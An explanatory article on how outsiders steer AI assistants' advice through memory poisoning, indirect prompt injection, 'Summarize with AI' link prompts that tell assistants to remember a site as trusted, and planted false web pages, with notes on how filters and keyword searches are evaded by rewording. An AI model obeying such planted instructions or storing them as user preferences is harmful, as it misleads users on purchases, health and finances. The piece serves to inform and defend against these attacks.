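# Can AI companies' defences keep pace with attacks on chatbot memory and AI recommendations?

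## How assistants remember, and how outsiders can steer their advice

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot run on large language models, programs that write by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the text so far. A model by itself carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so the companies have added persistent memory, which stores information about a user or a task and brings it into later conversations. Many assistants also read web pages, emails and files before they answer. People use them to choose products, check health claims and follow the news, which gives outsiders a reason to tamper with what the assistants store and read. A firm that wants customers can try to plant a note in the memory of a stranger's assistant, or a false claim on a page that the assistant will read. The companies respond with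 patches, filters and restrictions.

### What an assistant stores

ChatGPT's oldest kind of memory is a list of short notes called "saved memories", which dates from April 2024, according to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's mid-2026 account of the system. ChatGPT wrote these notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip. A year later OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that goes through a user's past chats and selects what to keep. The 2026 version bases all of ChatGPT's memory on that process and shows the user a summary of the result. According to the help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can now draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. The summary doesn't cover everything ChatGPT can draw on.

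Claude keeps its memory as short files, sorted by topic, which the user can open and edit. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* that the same files would serve both ordinary chat and Cowork, its agent. An agent is an assistant that takes actions with tools, such as editing documents, running code or sending emails. Claude can also search old chats, a separate function that Anthropic explains in *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

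Some agents store more than facts. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes factual memory from records of past tasks and their outcomes, and from procedures that an agent can load and follow step by step. A false procedure directs what the agent does, rather than only misinforming it as a false fact would.

Users explicitly request few of the memories that ChatGPT stores about them. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 ChatGPT memories from people who had requested their own data and donated it. Only 84, about 4%, followed an explicit request to remember, change or forget something. The researchers searched for words such as "remember" and "store", so they will have missed some requests, and their data predate the 2026 system. But that system relies even less on explicit requests, so a user who opens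 their list of memories today is likely to find many entries they never asked for.

### One memory in four steps

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a memory into six phases. Two are the spread of memories between agents and their eventual deletion. In the other four, the system writes the memory, stores it, retrieves it and lets it influence an answer. OpenAI's own shopping example includes these four. In it, a diver has previously told ChatGPT about a Sony camera, its underwater housing and two models of flash.

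Dash, Ge and colleagues describe four triggers for saving information to an agent's memory. The agent may receive an explicit instruction to save something, in which case it stores what was specified. It may be following a developer's standing instruction to keep anything relevant. The system may condense a long conversation into notes when the conversation ends or reaches its length limit. Or the agent may finish a task and turn the steps into a reusable procedure. In all but the first case, the model's own judgment determines what is stored.

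The system may merge a stored note with others, shorten it or drop it, and rewording can change what the note claims. In an experiment Lin and colleagues describe, a user made a claim in one session and the researchers tested the agent in a new one. The stored notes sometimes expressed the claim with more confidence than the user had. When the researchers edited the notes, the agents relied on the claim less.

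Weeks later the diver asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure underwater. The next step is retrieval, which selects stored memories or outside documents and adds them to the model's input. Designs differ. OpenClaw, one of the two agents that Dash, Ge and colleagues tested, reads its memory only when it calls a search tool. The other, Hermes, copies a snapshot of its memory into the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) at the start of every session. ChatGPT in 2025 worked more like Hermes. The software developer Simon Willison reported that it kept a detailed summary of earlier conversations in the system prompt. He drew on *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger described finding entries there on his profession and home city, each tagged "Confidence=high".

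Without the memory, ChatGPT gave the diver a generic checklist, but with it, ChatGPT named one flash trigger that fitted the diver's housing and flash. The feature is meant to narrow the options like this, but the narrowing doesn't depend on who wrote the note. If a manufacturer had managed to plant a line presenting its own trigger as the diver's favourite, that line would have reached the model by the same path.

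### Why the model can't simply ignore planted text

Before the model answers, the developer's instructions, the user's question, the retrieved notes and any web pages become one sequence of tokens. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the model makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data within that sequence. For example, a job candidate might hide a line in a CV that orders the system to approve it. When a recruiter asks a model to score the CV, the model may follow that line as if the recruiter had typed it.

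Security researchers call this prompt injection, which means using text to make a language model follow an outsider's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. In a direct injection, the attacker enters the text into the assistant. In an indirect injection, like the one in the CV, the attacker places the text in content the assistant reads, such as a web page, an email or a file, and doesn't need access to the assistant.

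Engineers have fixed this weakness in other systems. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that telephone networks once carried voices and control signals on the same channel, so a caller could control the switch by whistling. Phone companies fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Databases have a similar fix in parameterised queries, which pass a visitor's text in a form that the database can never run as an instruction. Language models have no separate channel for instructions, and David C thinks there's a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed as completely.

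Developers try to mark the difference by wrapping each part of the input in tags that label it as the user's words, a tool's output and so on, and by training models to give outside material no authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether those labels register inside the model. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, using identical text under different tags so that it could learn only the effect of the tag. Then they gave the model text that was written like a user's message but tagged as tool output. In one model, the classifier rated this text 87.6% "user" and 9.3% "tool", so the style had outweighed the tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

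Ye and colleagues infer that current defences mostly recognise attacks that resemble known ones. Labels can still help, and David C cites Microsoft research in which marking off outside material made injection harder. But this only makes an attack less likely, whereas the database engineers could rule it out.

### How one exposure becomes lasting influence

The effect of an ordinary injection typically ends with the conversation. In memory poisoning, the attacker gets an unauthorised instruction or a false fact into the assistant's persistent memory, and it comes back in later sessions even when the assistant is no longer reading the original page. According to Dash, Ge and colleagues, memory poisoning needs only one successful write, whereas the attack text in a prompt injection has to be present every time.

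This is a problem for defences that work most of the time. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a filter stops nine in ten attempts to write to memory, and a user comes across twenty poisoned pages in a year. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

The delay also hides the cause. Lin and colleagues point out that the attack is over before its effect begins, so a check that examines one exchange at a time never covers both. OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that deleting a chat may not delete the memories it produced. To trace a suspicious memory, users need its provenance, a record of where it came from and whether they confirmed it. Dash, Ge and colleagues found no robust way of tracking this in current systems. ChatGPT can list sources under a personalised answer, but OpenAI cautions that the list may be incomplete.

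It is less clear how much of this happens outside laboratories. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (November 2026), David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at Conscia, said attackers weren't using the technique broadly yet and most demonstrations came from security researchers. Marketers seem to have adopted the technique sooner than criminals, since Microsoft had already found ordinary companies hiding "remember us" instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons.

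### Two routes to a steered recommendation

Recommendation poisoning, which Microsoft calls "AI Recommendation Poisoning", is memory poisoning that aims to make an assistant favour a company or source. Microsoft lists several methods. A link can open the assistant with a prompt already filled in. A document, email or web page can contain hidden instructions. An attacker can also trick the user into pasting in text. With links and pasted text, the attacker's words arrive as the user's input, so even a model that tracked its sources perfectly would attribute them to the user.

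An outsider can also plant false content on pages that the assistant reads when it answers, without touching its memory. A fake product comparison only has to appear in the search results and look like evidence, so it needs no hidden instruction.

A poisoned memory affects one user across many conversations and remains after the page that planted it is gone. A false page can affect anyone whose question leads the assistant to it, but only while the page is online and the assistant keeps selecting it. Taking down the page therefore doesn't correct memories that already contain its claim, and other users can still be misled by the page after one user's memory is cleared.

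Memory and web content can influence each other. OpenAI confirms that ChatGPT may use remembered details to word its web searches, so a planted preference could affect which pages it finds. TechRadar also reported on a threat model from the security company Forcepoint in which hidden text on a web page becomes a "fact" that an agent trusts weeks later in unrelated tasks (*Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, August 2026).

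Labelled advertising in an assistant's answer differs from recommendation poisoning because the label lets the reader discount the claim, and the company behind the assistant has agreed to carry the ad. Microsoft compares recommendation poisoning with adware because it persists on the user's side, arrives without informed consent and keeps promoting the same brand. On this view, planting a recommendation for an accountant counts as poisoning even if the accountant is excellent.

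Ordinary error is harder to distinguish from an attack. OpenAI gives the example of ChatGPT still suggesting takeaways in Singapore after the user has flown home. Dash, Wu and colleagues judged 84% of the memories in their sample to be directly grounded in what users had said, which leaves about one in six with a looser basis but no sign of an attacker. A user who gets an odd recommendation can't easily know which of these causes is behind it. For the company, the big difference is that an attacker will look for a way around the fix.

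### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves the aim, under stated test conditions. The rate depends heavily on which aim the tester counts. Dash, Ge and colleagues count an attack as successful once the planted instruction appears in memory, and they separately measure how often such an entry affects a later session.

Suppose a tester tries 100 times to make an assistant favour a fictitious hotel chain. Forty notes get into memory, and ten of those later change which hotel the assistant recommends. Storing a note succeeded in 40% of attempts, the stored notes worked in 25% of cases, and the full attack succeeded in 10% of attempts. A headline could accurately use any of these figures.

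Now the company adds a filter that blocks pages where the word "remember" appears near a brand name. The tester repeats the same attack, and only two of the 100 notes get into memory. An adaptive attacker, who knows or probes the defence and changes the attack to get past it, would drop the word and write a bland sentence about where business travellers like to stay. If 35 of those notes get in, the filter gives very little protection, and the 2% rate applies only to an attacker who gives up after the first try. David C warns against relying on such block lists because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which human attackers and adaptive methods succeeded close to 100% of the time against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

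### Three yardsticks for keeping pace

One way to measure whether defences keep pace is to compare the time from report to repair with the time from repair to the next working variant. If a company takes 30 days to fix a flaw and researchers take ten to get around the fix, a known attack works for 30 days out of every 40. In general, the exposed share of time is R/(R + V), where R is the repair time and V is the time until the next variant. A company can reduce that share by patching faster, or by making a deeper repair that takes longer to defeat. The measure somewhat understates exposure because it counts only from when somebody reports a flaw, and criminals don't report the flaws they find.

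Dates also don't show how reliably an attack works. The measure for that is how often an adaptive attacker succeeds, considered alongside how many tries they had and how much they knew about the defence. Even a 1% success rate would produce 1,000 poisoned memories if 100,000 people brought their assistants to a poisoned page.

The remaining measure is how much harm a successful attack can still do. David C argues that designers should assume some injections will get through and limit what they can achieve. David C also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to the level of any party whose information it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then lose access to any tool the stranger shouldn't control. Kasabji's advice to have a person approve payments and contracts has the same purpose. By this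 measure, a company could let quite a few attacks through and still keep pace, provided they do little harm.

This yardstick is harder to apply to advice, because the answer itself does the damage. An assistant without tools can't move money, but it can still recommend the wrong pension fund. The harm then depends on how many answers one planted claim can affect, how long the claim lasts, whether the user can find and remove it, and what the question was about. A biased answer about a medicine can do much more harm than a biased restaurant tip.

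## "Summarize with AI" buttons that write to an assistant's memory

Many websites now have "Summarize with AI" buttons that open an article in the reader's own assistant. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that some companies had added an instruction to the summary request, telling the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The report is the main evidence that ordinary businesses, not only researchers, attempt memory poisoning.

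### From one click to a biased answer

The button is a link to the assistant's website, with a prompt in the address. When a reader clicks it, the assistant opens with the prompt already in its input box. Microsoft says Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok all accept these links.

Microsoft illustrates the danger with a hypothetical chief financial officer (CFO) who clicks such a button on a blog post, reads the summary and forgets about it. The button's prompt also describes Relecloud, a fictitious company, as the best cloud provider for large businesses, and the assistant stores that description in its memory. Weeks later, the CFO asks the assistant to research cloud providers. The stored description leads it to strongly favour Relecloud, and the CFO's company commits millions to a multi-year contract. The security company Tenable notes that ChatGPT's memory is on by default.

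Microsoft demonstrated only the first half of this scenario. Its researchers made a button for a fictional site called productivityhub, clicked it, and then found the site in the assistant's list of memories as a trusted source. They didn't name the assistant or publish an example of the memory changing a later answer. The biased recommendation and the contract remain hypothetical, though plausible given how stored notes reach the model.

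Most of the real prompts in the report were also milder than the Relecloud one. Microsoft printed six with the names removed. Five instruct the assistant to treat a site as a source to cite or consult, and only the sixth, for an event-planning service, promotes the service itself. Being cited more often doesn't necessarily win a site customers. But several of the prompts promoted health or financial sites, where relying on one source could do real damage, and the most aggressive ones put whole paragraphs of marketing copy into memory.

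Microsoft also raises a risk it didn't test. Many of these sites have comment sections or forums, and an assistant that has stored a site as authoritative may also treat strangers' posts there as reliable. A company that only wanted more citations could then expose its readers to claims from people it doesn't control.

### What the numbers cover

The researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts meant to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes (the report's summary gives the figure as "over 50"). The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services, software and recipes. All were real businesses, not hackers or scammers, and one sold security products.

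Some accounts misreport the 50 prompts as 50 companies. For example, the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) refers to "over 50 companies". Search Engine Journal's *Microsoft: 'Summarize With AI' Buttons Used To Poison AI Recommendations* gives the correct figures of 50 attempts and 31 companies.

Microsoft counted distinct prompts, so a prompt on a rarely visited page and a prompt in a newsletter with a million subscribers would each count once. Microsoft also doesn't say how many AI links it reviewed, so nobody can work out what share carried a memory instruction. The buttons sit on websites, and the email count would miss any button whose link nobody emailed, so the number of companies using these prompts was probably well above 31.

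The bigger gap is that Microsoft has no figures on how many people clicked, how often an assistant stored the note, or whether anyone bought something different as a result. It does say that the prompts' effectiveness varied by assistant and over time. In Copilot, some previously reported behaviours could no longer be reproduced, which is encouraging, but Microsoft doesn't say how many attempts still worked. Its claim that the technique is "already widespread" is fair if it means that many marketers are trying it, but the data don't show whether it works on many people.

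No one appears to have repeated Microsoft's count. The closest later measurement, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), found planted prompts across thousands of web pages and hosts. Most came from a small set of templates, but there were also many rare variants. These prompts target AI systems that read the page, and the study doesn't count links behind buttons, so its total is weak evidence of how common the buttons are. Casey Markee, a consultant to food and lifestyle bloggers, writes in Search Engine Land's *AI buttons* that "hundreds of bloggers" have started experimenting with AI buttons. He gives no source for the figure, and some of those buttons don't ask the assistant to remember anything.

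### Ready-made tools and the case for them

Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that marketers had built for it. The best known is CiteMET, short for "Cited, Memorable, Effective, Trackable". It began with *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack* (Yesilyurt, 2025), a post by a marketer who was losing visitors from Google. He proposed buttons like those for sharing on social media, but which would share the page with the reader's assistant. He compared this to building an email list and called it "SEO for AI memory", after search engine optimisation, the work of getting pages to rank well in search results.

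One of his suggestions was for online shops to promote the buttons before Black Friday, through newsletters, product pages and QR codes on television, so that the brand would already be in the assistants' memory when customers asked them what to buy.

Yesilyurt gave away a link generator and a plugin for WordPress, a popular system for running websites. The generator's page, *AI Share Button URL Creator*, promises to build a brand's "presence in AI memory". LLMrefs, a company that tracks how brands rank in AI search, offers a free code package called *citemet*. As James Berry explains in *CiteMET grows your LLM traffic with AI share URL buttons*, a website owner enters a page address and a brand name, and the package generates links for ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini, Grok, Claude and others. The sample template asks the assistant to remember the brand as an expert in a topic the owner chooses.

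Without such a tool, each company would have to work out every assistant's link format and write its own prompts. The tools also make the practice harder to stop, because if an assistant changes its link format, one maintainer can update the package for everyone who uses it.

The evidence that CiteMET brings in visitors is thin. Yesilyurt published charts of traffic from ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, but he wrote that he had come up with the idea that day, so the charts can hardly isolate the effect of stored memories. Markee has better data from Leite's Culinaria, a food blog that added AI summaries and buttons in June 2025. Visits from ChatGPT rose from 232 to 1,835 between one November-to-March period and the next. But there was no comparison group, and some of that rise would probably have happened without the buttons.

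Markee's click counts are more useful because Microsoft couldn't measure clicks. On the blog's recipe pages, readers clicked 5,416 times for ingredient substitutions and 745 times for a summary. So people do use buttons like these, at least on one well-known site. Markee doesn't say whether the prompts behind those clicks also asked ChatGPT to remember the blog.

The makers defend the buttons as a service to readers. Berry argues that someone who clicks gets a summary or analysis that is "actually useful to them". He also advises against prompts that tell the assistant to ignore its previous instructions, because he says AI platforms detect them.

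Markee, who makes a more careful case, agrees that hidden instructions are deceptive and that site owners should avoid them. But he says most buttons fill in a prompt that users can read, edit or ignore, so he considers them closer to a bookmark than to an attack. He adds that the resulting memory affects only the person who clicked and doesn't retrain the model. Berry suggests the method could reach further because shared conversations may end up in the training data of future models, but he offers no evidence.

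Markee is right about some buttons. A reader who clicks "Remember this site" gets what they asked for if the assistant remembers the site. "Summarize with AI" is different because the label doesn't mention memory. People in marketing have objected to this too. Search Engine Journal criticised Yesilyurt's buttons because users can't tell from the link that it will write to their ChatGPT memory.

The bookmark comparison also fails after the click, because a bookmark does nothing until the reader opens it, while a memory can influence an answer months later without the reader thinking of the site. A bookmark also contains no endorsement of the site. One of Markee's examples of good practice is a button on an air-fryer cod recipe that sends the assistant a request to associate the site with expertise in such recipes. The reader may have wanted to save the recipe, but the claim of expertise comes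 from the site's owner.

### Whether the user has to press Enter

Markee's defence depends on readers seeing the prompt before the assistant receives it. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) describes how ChatGPT used to submit a prompt as soon as a user clicked a link, before they could read it, even if the prompt asked ChatGPT to save something to memory.

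Tenable reported this to OpenAI on 15 April 2025. OpenAI said on 30 April that a fix had reached everyone, but on 6 May Tenable found that the problem persisted. On 11 July, 87 days after the report and three days before Tenable planned to publish, OpenAI said it had added protections against automatic submission. Yesilyurt had already published his method on 29 June, so its first users could probably plant a memory in ChatGPT with a single click.

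The July protections rely on a label that browsers attach to requests to show whether they came from another website. OpenAI seems to have since tightened the rule. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *It's Dead Jim?*, a user who had made ChatGPT their browser's search engine complained that links now only filled in the prompt box. The thread is undated, but the user's link selected a GPT-5 model, which OpenAI released after the July fix. In *ChatGPT Auto Submit Query*, a note to a small browser add-on, eeriemyxi (2026) also says that ChatGPT inserts the prompt but deliberately doesn't submit it. Microsoft's statement that the prompts "execute automatically" was therefore probably out of date for ChatGPT by the time the report appeared.

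On Claude's website, links only fill in the prompt box, and the user has to press Enter to send the prompt. But Luz (2026), in *Claudy Day*, found that an attacker could put instructions in the link that were invisible in the box but that Claude would still process. Anthropic has fixed this. In Oasis Security's *PromptFiction*, Luz described a separate problem with the desktop app, which automatically submitted prompts from links in the app's own format. Since version 1.1.2321, the app has waited for the user to send the prompt.

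There is less to report from the other companies. In October 2025 the security company LayerX showed that Comet, Perplexity's browser, treated parts of a link as instructions and could search the assistant's memory in response. According to PPC Land, Perplexity replied that it saw "no security impact". No change to how xAI handles pre-filled prompts has turned up either. Cyber Security News reported that a different injection flaw in Grok still worked eleven weeks after researchers told xAI about it.

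It isn't clear how Google's Gemini handles these links. Berry lists a link format for it, but a browser extension called *Send to Gemini* exists to fill in and submit prompts from links, which suggests that Gemini doesn't do this by itself. Berry and Yesilyurt both say that Google's AI Mode, the chat version of its search engine, does take prompts from links. No statement from Google on the risk has been found.

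OpenAI and Anthropic have thus blocked attacks that needed only a click. This helps most against attackers who send people links they didn't mean to follow. It helps less with the buttons, because someone who clicks "Summarize with AI" wants the summary and has good reason to press Enter. The assistant then receives the memory request as if it came from the user. Microsoft says Copilot separates user instructions from external content, but this can help here only if Copilot also tracks which words came from a link.

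### Hovering over links and checking memories

Microsoft advises users to hover over a link before clicking, to see where it leads and whether it contains a prompt. This can work on a computer, although the address is long and full of codes for spaces and punctuation. Phones have no practical equivalent, and Berry says that most AI use happens on mobile. Yesilyurt also recommends link shorteners for counting clicks, and hovering over a shortened link shows neither the assistant's address nor the prompt.

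Reading the text in the input box before pressing Enter is a better check. It works on a phone and with a shortened link, if the assistant displays everything it will receive and waits for the user to submit it.

The report also tells users to look through their assistant's memories and delete any they don't remember creating. Dash, Wu and colleagues found that ChatGPT users explicitly request very few of their memories, so people who followed this advice could delete most of what makes the feature useful. A narrower rule would be to look for entries that praise a company or call a website trusted, authoritative or expert, since people seldom tell an assistant such things. This would still miss a planted note worded as a personal preference, such as a liking for one brand of running shoe.

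Microsoft also suggests clearing the memory from time to time, which removes planted notes but also everything else. Finally, it suggests asking the assistant to explain any recommendation that looks suspicious. This could reveal a planted note, but only to users who already suspect something, and Microsoft itself argues that people may not realise that anything has happened to their assistant.

### What a keyword search catches

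Microsoft published search queries that security teams can use to find suspicious links in a company's emails, Teams messages and records of clicks. A query selects links to sites with names such as "chatgpt", "claude" or "copilot" in the address, then extracts the prompt and checks it for seven words: remember, memory, trusted, authoritative, future, citation and cite. All six prompts that Microsoft printed contain at least one of these words.

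This is a sensible way to find companies that copied a template unchanged. It takes little work, and a team can use the click records to identify which employees followed a link and ask them to check their assistants' memories. A match doesn't prove that an assistant stored anything, and some matches will be innocent, such as a link that opens ChatGPT with a request for help with citation styles.

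Rewording a prompt can easily get it past the search. The prompt in the cod recipe's button uses "associate" where others use "remember", and the query catches it only because it ends with "for future reference". Without those three words, the prompt would mean much the same, but the search would miss it. Writing the prompt in German could also get it past the search. A longer list of words would catch some of these variants but also cause more false alarms.

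The wording can keep changing even if marketers aren't trying to hide from Microsoft. Yesilyurt's original post, from June 2025, already had different wording for each of five assistants, and he urged readers to try variations and keep the ones that earned the most citations. This is ordinary marketing practice, but it changes the wording as steadily as an attacker would to get past a filter.

Microsoft's queries miss some links regardless of their wording, because they look for the prompt only in the parts of an address named "q" or "prompt", and only on listed sites. Berry's Gemini links put the prompt under another name. Yesilyurt's Grok links go through x.com and his AI Mode links go through Google's ordinary search address, and neither is on Microsoft's list. The queries also miss shortened links unless the team expands them first. Microsoft could close most of these gaps by adding more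 sites and names. It says that teams can apply the same logic to web proxy logs and browser histories, which would also cover buttons that nobody sent by email.

The limited period the queries cover is harder to fix. The sample queries cover one week, and Microsoft says teams can extend them to 30 days. A memory can last much longer, so by the time an employee notices an odd recommendation, the click that caused it may be too old for the queries to find.

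## False web pages that assistants repeat as advice

An outsider can also steer an assistant's advice without a button or stored memory, by publishing a false web page. In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tried this with a joke page. Lily Ray, a search consultant, had told him that companies all over the web were influencing AI answers with articles on their own sites, and he wanted to see whether it was that easy.

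### One invented contest

Germain posted an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, he credited himself with 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, an event that doesn't exist. He listed himself above some real reporters, who had given permission, and some invented ones.

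Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, the Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) were repeating the ranking. Gemini copied the text almost word for word. Anthropic's Claude didn't repeat it, but Gizmodo says Claude may only have been slower to pick up the page, so this one test doesn't show that Claude was more careful.

When Gizmodo asked again later, Google's AI Overview answered that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating, and ChatGPT attributed the claim to a single misleading or humorous source. By then the BBC had published Germain's account and others had written about the hoax, so it isn't clear whether the companies had corrected this one answer or their systems had found the new articles.

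Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take the title by publishing an article claiming she had won a later contest. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain said the AI still named him as champion, probably because more pages repeated his claim. One of those pages was his own BBC article, which said the claim was false.

Germain had planted a second list, of traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. Kendra Pierre-Louis searched for it while interviewing him for Scientific American, and Google's AI Overview described two of the officers he had invented. Google had already told Germain that it knew about the problem and was working on it. Correcting one answer doesn't achieve much if the next fake takes about 20 minutes to make, as Gizmodo estimates.

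### Why an empty topic is easy to capture

If a thousand web pages discuss a question, an assistant's search has to select a false page ahead of most of them, and the model may then notice that the others disagree. Germain's page was the only one about hot-dog-eating journalists. Researchers call this lack of other pages on a topic a data void.

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, tested how often a single page can fill a data void, a topic with little or no reliable information online. They made up 56 harmless claims about business, health, law, politics and technology, such as that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. They published one page on each claim and, 25 days later, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the claims. In 31% of 504 responses, the assistant cited the planted page, used its content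 or at least listed it as a source. About 73% of the responses that cited or used a page gave no warning about it.

The site that hosted the page made the biggest difference:

| Site hosting the planted page | ChatGPT | Gemini | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain over six years old, indexed automatically | 38% | 78% | 52% |
| New site, submitted to Google by hand | 43% | 14% | 30% |
| New site, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

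An established reporter's personal site is probably closer to the first row than the last, so Germain had an advantage over a stranger with a new blog. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that even 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site earned no citations within a week. But when they posted about an invented concept on platforms that the assistants already cited often, eight of ten AI search services cited the posts within seven days.

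Guerra and colleagues always included the invented term or claim in their questions. In their example, a parent asks whether a made-up supplement called Ulvexa is safe for a child. They didn't test the broader question of which supplements are safe for children, where an unknown page would have to compete with pages about real supplements. To profit from answers about Ulvexa, a seller would first have to get people to ask about it, perhaps by praising it in a parents' forum.

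Competition seems to protect the broader questions. Liu and colleagues also planted posts on a topic where people had already published many opinions. Among the services that cited these posts at least once, 19% of later answers cited them, compared with 63% for the invented concept. A distinctive claim from the posts appeared in 3.5% of the answers, compared with 32% for the invented concept.

Assistants also do fairly well on false stories that have attracted attention. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, to write 30 questions based on recent falsehoods from China, Iran and Russia. On average, the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. Every chatbot rejected the premise of a question about why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had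 in fact shelled. These were current events, so the chatbots presumably had accurate reports to draw on.

Germain's result therefore applies best to subjects that few people have written about. He told Scientific American that he would trust AI on Plato's main ideas, but not on product recommendations, breaking news or local businesses. The experiment by Guerra and colleagues supports him on news, since the models were most likely to accept claims attached to a recent event. They were least likely to accept claims when the question was built on a conspiracy theory, perhaps because such questions made them more cautious.

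A data void can mislead people even if nobody is trying to sell them anything. *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (Elliott, 2026) describes how a ProPublica reporter had nearly finished a story when he came to believe that he had missed something major. He had been misled by a real company's fictional website and Google's unreliable AI answers. One puzzle was why the phone numbers listed online for a multinational oil storage company matched those of a Houston baklava caterer and a Dallas-area taxi service. Most people asking about an obscure firm don't have the time and training he had to check such things.

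### From hot dogs to medicines and retirement savings

Germain found companies using the same method on subjects where a bad answer can do harm. A cannabis gummy brand got AI to describe its products as "free from side effects", which is untrue. Answers about another medical product drew on a fake study that a company put online. Press releases promoting the top-listed firms were the direct source of answers about the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey and the best "gold IRA" companies, which sell American retirement accounts that hold gold.

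A paid press release works well for this because it puts the company's own words on sites with an established reputation. A self-published ranking costs even less. For example, the company writes an article on the ten best accounting programs and puts its own first. Germain mentioned a study in which ChatGPT cited such articles in "something like 44 percent" of searches for the best of something. He didn't name the study, and an assistant can cite a company's list without adopting its order, so the figure is weak evidence of how often these pages change ChatGPT's advice.

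Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is marketers' term for writing and placing web content so that AI systems will use it. *GEOHunter* (2026) describes agencies in China that advertise distribution to a dozen content platforms as a way to get AI assistants to recommend a brand. Chinese regulators treat such undisclosed promotion as a consumer-protection problem. Several of the companies that make the assistants also run platforms where anyone can post. Liu and colleagues found that Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, took 24% of its citations from Baidu-owned sites, about 14 times the share that other assistants gave those sites.

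Liu and colleagues also bought the service. For $14, a vendor published 13 posts on five platforms within 28 minutes, all about a made-up research topic. Within an hour, one assistant cited a post and repeated details that its earlier answers hadn't included. This was a single purchase on a topic with no competition, so it doesn't show that $14 could get a mattress recommended over established brands.

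Where the agencies place a page probably matters more than their advice on how to write it. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) followed AI answers in two markets for 90 days. Pages whose titles and paragraphs matched people's questions got more citations, but other commonly recommended practices made no visible difference between pages on the same website. Whether the assistant's own search found a page explained much more about which pages were cited. Guerra and colleagues also detected no benefit from adding statistics, citations and an early summary to their planted pages. They could rule out a doubling of the odds, but not a smaller effect.

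### Google's rule against manipulating AI answers

Google changed its definition of spam on 15 May 2026. A March 2025 copy of its policy defined spam as web content designed to deceive users or to manipulate Google's search systems "in order to rank highly". The current policy covers techniques for getting those systems to feature content prominently, and gives "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as an example. Sites that break the policy may rank lower or disappear from the results. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* notes that these penalties can apply to a site that uses spam tactics to get its brand into an AI answer.

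Ten days later, Ticong (2026) reported in *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* that Google said it was only clarifying rules it already enforced. PPC Land (2026) agrees that the update adds no new rules but sees it as closing a gap in the documentation. That gap existed because the old definition depended on ranking, so a company could have argued that a page written to supply a sentence for an AI Overview wasn't meant to rank.

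The detailed rules were mostly written for the older problem. Many of them, such as those on hidden text, keyword stuffing and paid links, concern how a page gets attention, whether or not its claims are true. Germain's article was a plainly written lie on his own site, so the new opening sentence covers it but these rules don't.

Google's rules are even harder to apply to paid press releases. Its link-spam rule forbids press releases containing links worded to improve another site's ranking. A separate rule bars outsiders from using a respected site's reputation to lift their own pages, but it lists press-release services as acceptable. A release that calls a clinic the best in Turkey but contains no such link seems to comply with both. Google would have to rely on its general ban on manipulating AI responses, and someone would have to decide when ordinary publicity becomes manipulation.

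Later in May, Google also warned companies against buying or manipulating mentions to influence AI responses, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2026). In the same week, it removed the delay between a page entering the search index and becoming available to AI responses. That should let both corrections and new fake pages reach AI responses sooner.

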